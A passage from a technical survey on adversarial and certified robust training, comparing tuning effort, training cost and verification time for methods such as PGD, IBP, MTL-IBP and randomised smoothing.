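| 30,000 | 164.6 | 100.3 | 41.9 |

On the full wheat data, with 504 plants and 55,067 inputs, the tailored solver finished in under five minutes, while CVXPY had not finished after a day. That gap is far larger than expected from the table, so CVXPY may have had trouble converging on the full data.

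Lasso solvers are fast too. The standard ones update one coefficient at a time and start each fit from the solution for a neighbouring *λ*. But the user also has to find a good *λ*. Five-fold cross-validation over 100 values requires 500 fits, while adversarial training with a default budget requires one. Adversarial training loses this advantage if the user would cross-validate its budget as well.

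### Choosing *λ*, *ε* and the schedule

Someone using adversarial training to protect against changes of up to 4/255 per colour value can set *ε* to 4/255 before training. The strength of a weight penalty, *λ*, has to be found by trial and error, because in a deep network its effect depends on the size and layout of the layers and on whether the software sums or averages the loss.

In linear regression, a user with no attacker in mind can start from the default budget of Ribeiro and colleagues, which they calculate from simulated noise. They leave out a factor of 3 that the theory requires, because the smaller budget predicted better in practice. On seven data sets, the adversarially trained models had an *R*² between 0 and 0.05 lower than that of a cross-validated lasso, for instance 0.34 against 0.38 on the Diabetes data. Under an l-infinity attack of 0.2, they had a higher *R*² than the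 lasso on all seven, for instance 0.20 against 0.04 on Diabetes.

A gradient penalty falls between the two. It already estimates the rise in loss at the chosen *ε*, so giving it the same weight as the ordinary loss is a natural starting point. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used equal weights for ResNet-50 but gave the penalty more weight for Swin-B.

Trying out coefficients can use up the time that the penalty saves. On Swin-B, a 100-epoch run with the penalty saves about as much time over PGD-3 as two 30-epoch trials take. A developer who tries three new coefficients for 30 epochs each before the full run therefore needs more time than PGD-3 would have taken with its published settings.

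The training schedule also needs tuning. For the penalised Swin-B, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used half the main learning rate of the adversarial recipe and a starting learning rate ten times higher. During warm-up, the attack steps in adversarial training grow over the first five epochs, as does the penalty's coefficient in penalised training.

Adversarial training has settings besides *ε*, such as the number of steps, the step size and the number of random restarts. The *ε* used in training can also differ from the one used in testing. Mao and colleagues got their best SABR network for CIFAR-10 at a test *ε* of 2/255 by training at 3/255. So although *ε* has a clear meaning as a description of the attacker, the best value for training may still have to be found by experiment.

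Certified training has the most settings to tune. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues considered seven l1 coefficients, three training budgets, three weights for the interval loss and four ways to divide the total between clean and robust losses. Trying every combination would take 252 training runs of about 10 hours each, or about 105 days on one GPU, before any verification. They used judgement to narrow the search.

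### Training for a certificate

IBP, the simplest certified training method, takes about twice as much compute per batch as ordinary training, because it passes a lower and an upper bound through the network. One-step adversarial training takes the same amount, and a gradient penalty takes more. Certified methods that add an attack also take more compute than IBP. The table gives Mao and colleagues' compute estimates, where *k* is the total number of attack steps including restarts, and the measured times for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 on one GPU. CROWN-IBP is a variant of IBP that uses tighter bounds for the final outputs.

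| Training | Cost per batch (ordinary = 1) | Training time | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | *k* + 1 | 17.8 hours | – |
| IBP | 2 | 3.1 hours | 5.3 hours |
| CROWN-IBP | 4 | 5.8 hours | 5.6 hours |
| SABR | *k* + 2 | 11.4 hours | 18.1 hours |
| MTL-IBP | *k* + 2 | 6.1 hours | 15.6 hours |

MTL-IBP trains faster than SABR because it uses one step per attack at this budget, whereas SABR uses ten. More steps would also have lowered MTL-IBP's certified accuracy. Similarly, CROWN-IBP took almost twice as long to train as IBP but had a lower certified accuracy, at 32.59% against 35.28%.

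Training with some methods takes much longer when there are many classes. TAPS uses interval bounds for the first part of the network and runs a separate attack on the rest for each class. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, training took 78 hours with TAPS and 19 hours with IBP.

All the certified methods in the table trained faster than PGD. Their main drawbacks are lower clean accuracy and, in many cases, long verification times. For MNIST at a budget of 0.3, IBP training took 43 minutes and verification almost 9 hours. On TinyImageNet, verifying the IBP network took only 1.4 hours, probably in part because the network misclassified almost three-quarters of the clean images, which therefore didn't need to be verified.

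### Computing a guarantee afterwards

A certificate covers one input, so a system that needs guarantees in use must compute a new one for every prediction. For a linear classifier, or a deep network certified by its row norms, this takes little more computation than the prediction itself, because the norms are the same for every input. The deep network's certificate is usually very weak, though. Interval bounds on an IBP-trained network take about two forward passes. A network trained with PGD or a gradient penalty usually needs a full verifier, which may reach its time limit without an answer. Finlay and Oberman's estimate for networks trained with a gradient penalty takes only one prediction and one gradient per image after some initial sampling, but it is not a proof.

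Randomised smoothing moves computation from training to prediction. It classifies many noisy copies of an input and uses how often each class wins to derive a guarantee that holds with high probability. According to Finlay and Oberman, each prediction takes tens of thousands of network evaluations. Smoothing suits l2 attacks better than l-infinity ones. In Mao and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, smoothing's best certified accuracy was 51.98% at 2/255 and 14.57% at 8/255, while MTL-IBP reached 64.41% and 35.41%.

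A developer who already has an adversarially trained network can also modify it to make verification easier. In *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, Han and Kim (2025) replace some of the ReLUs with linear functions and then continue adversarial training. They choose ReLUs that are often undecided and whose intervals, multiplied by the weights to the next layer, are wide. The verifier doesn't have to split a linear unit into cases, and the unit adds no approximation error of its own. Han and Kim report higher certified accuracy without certified training, so the only extra training is the fine-tuning.
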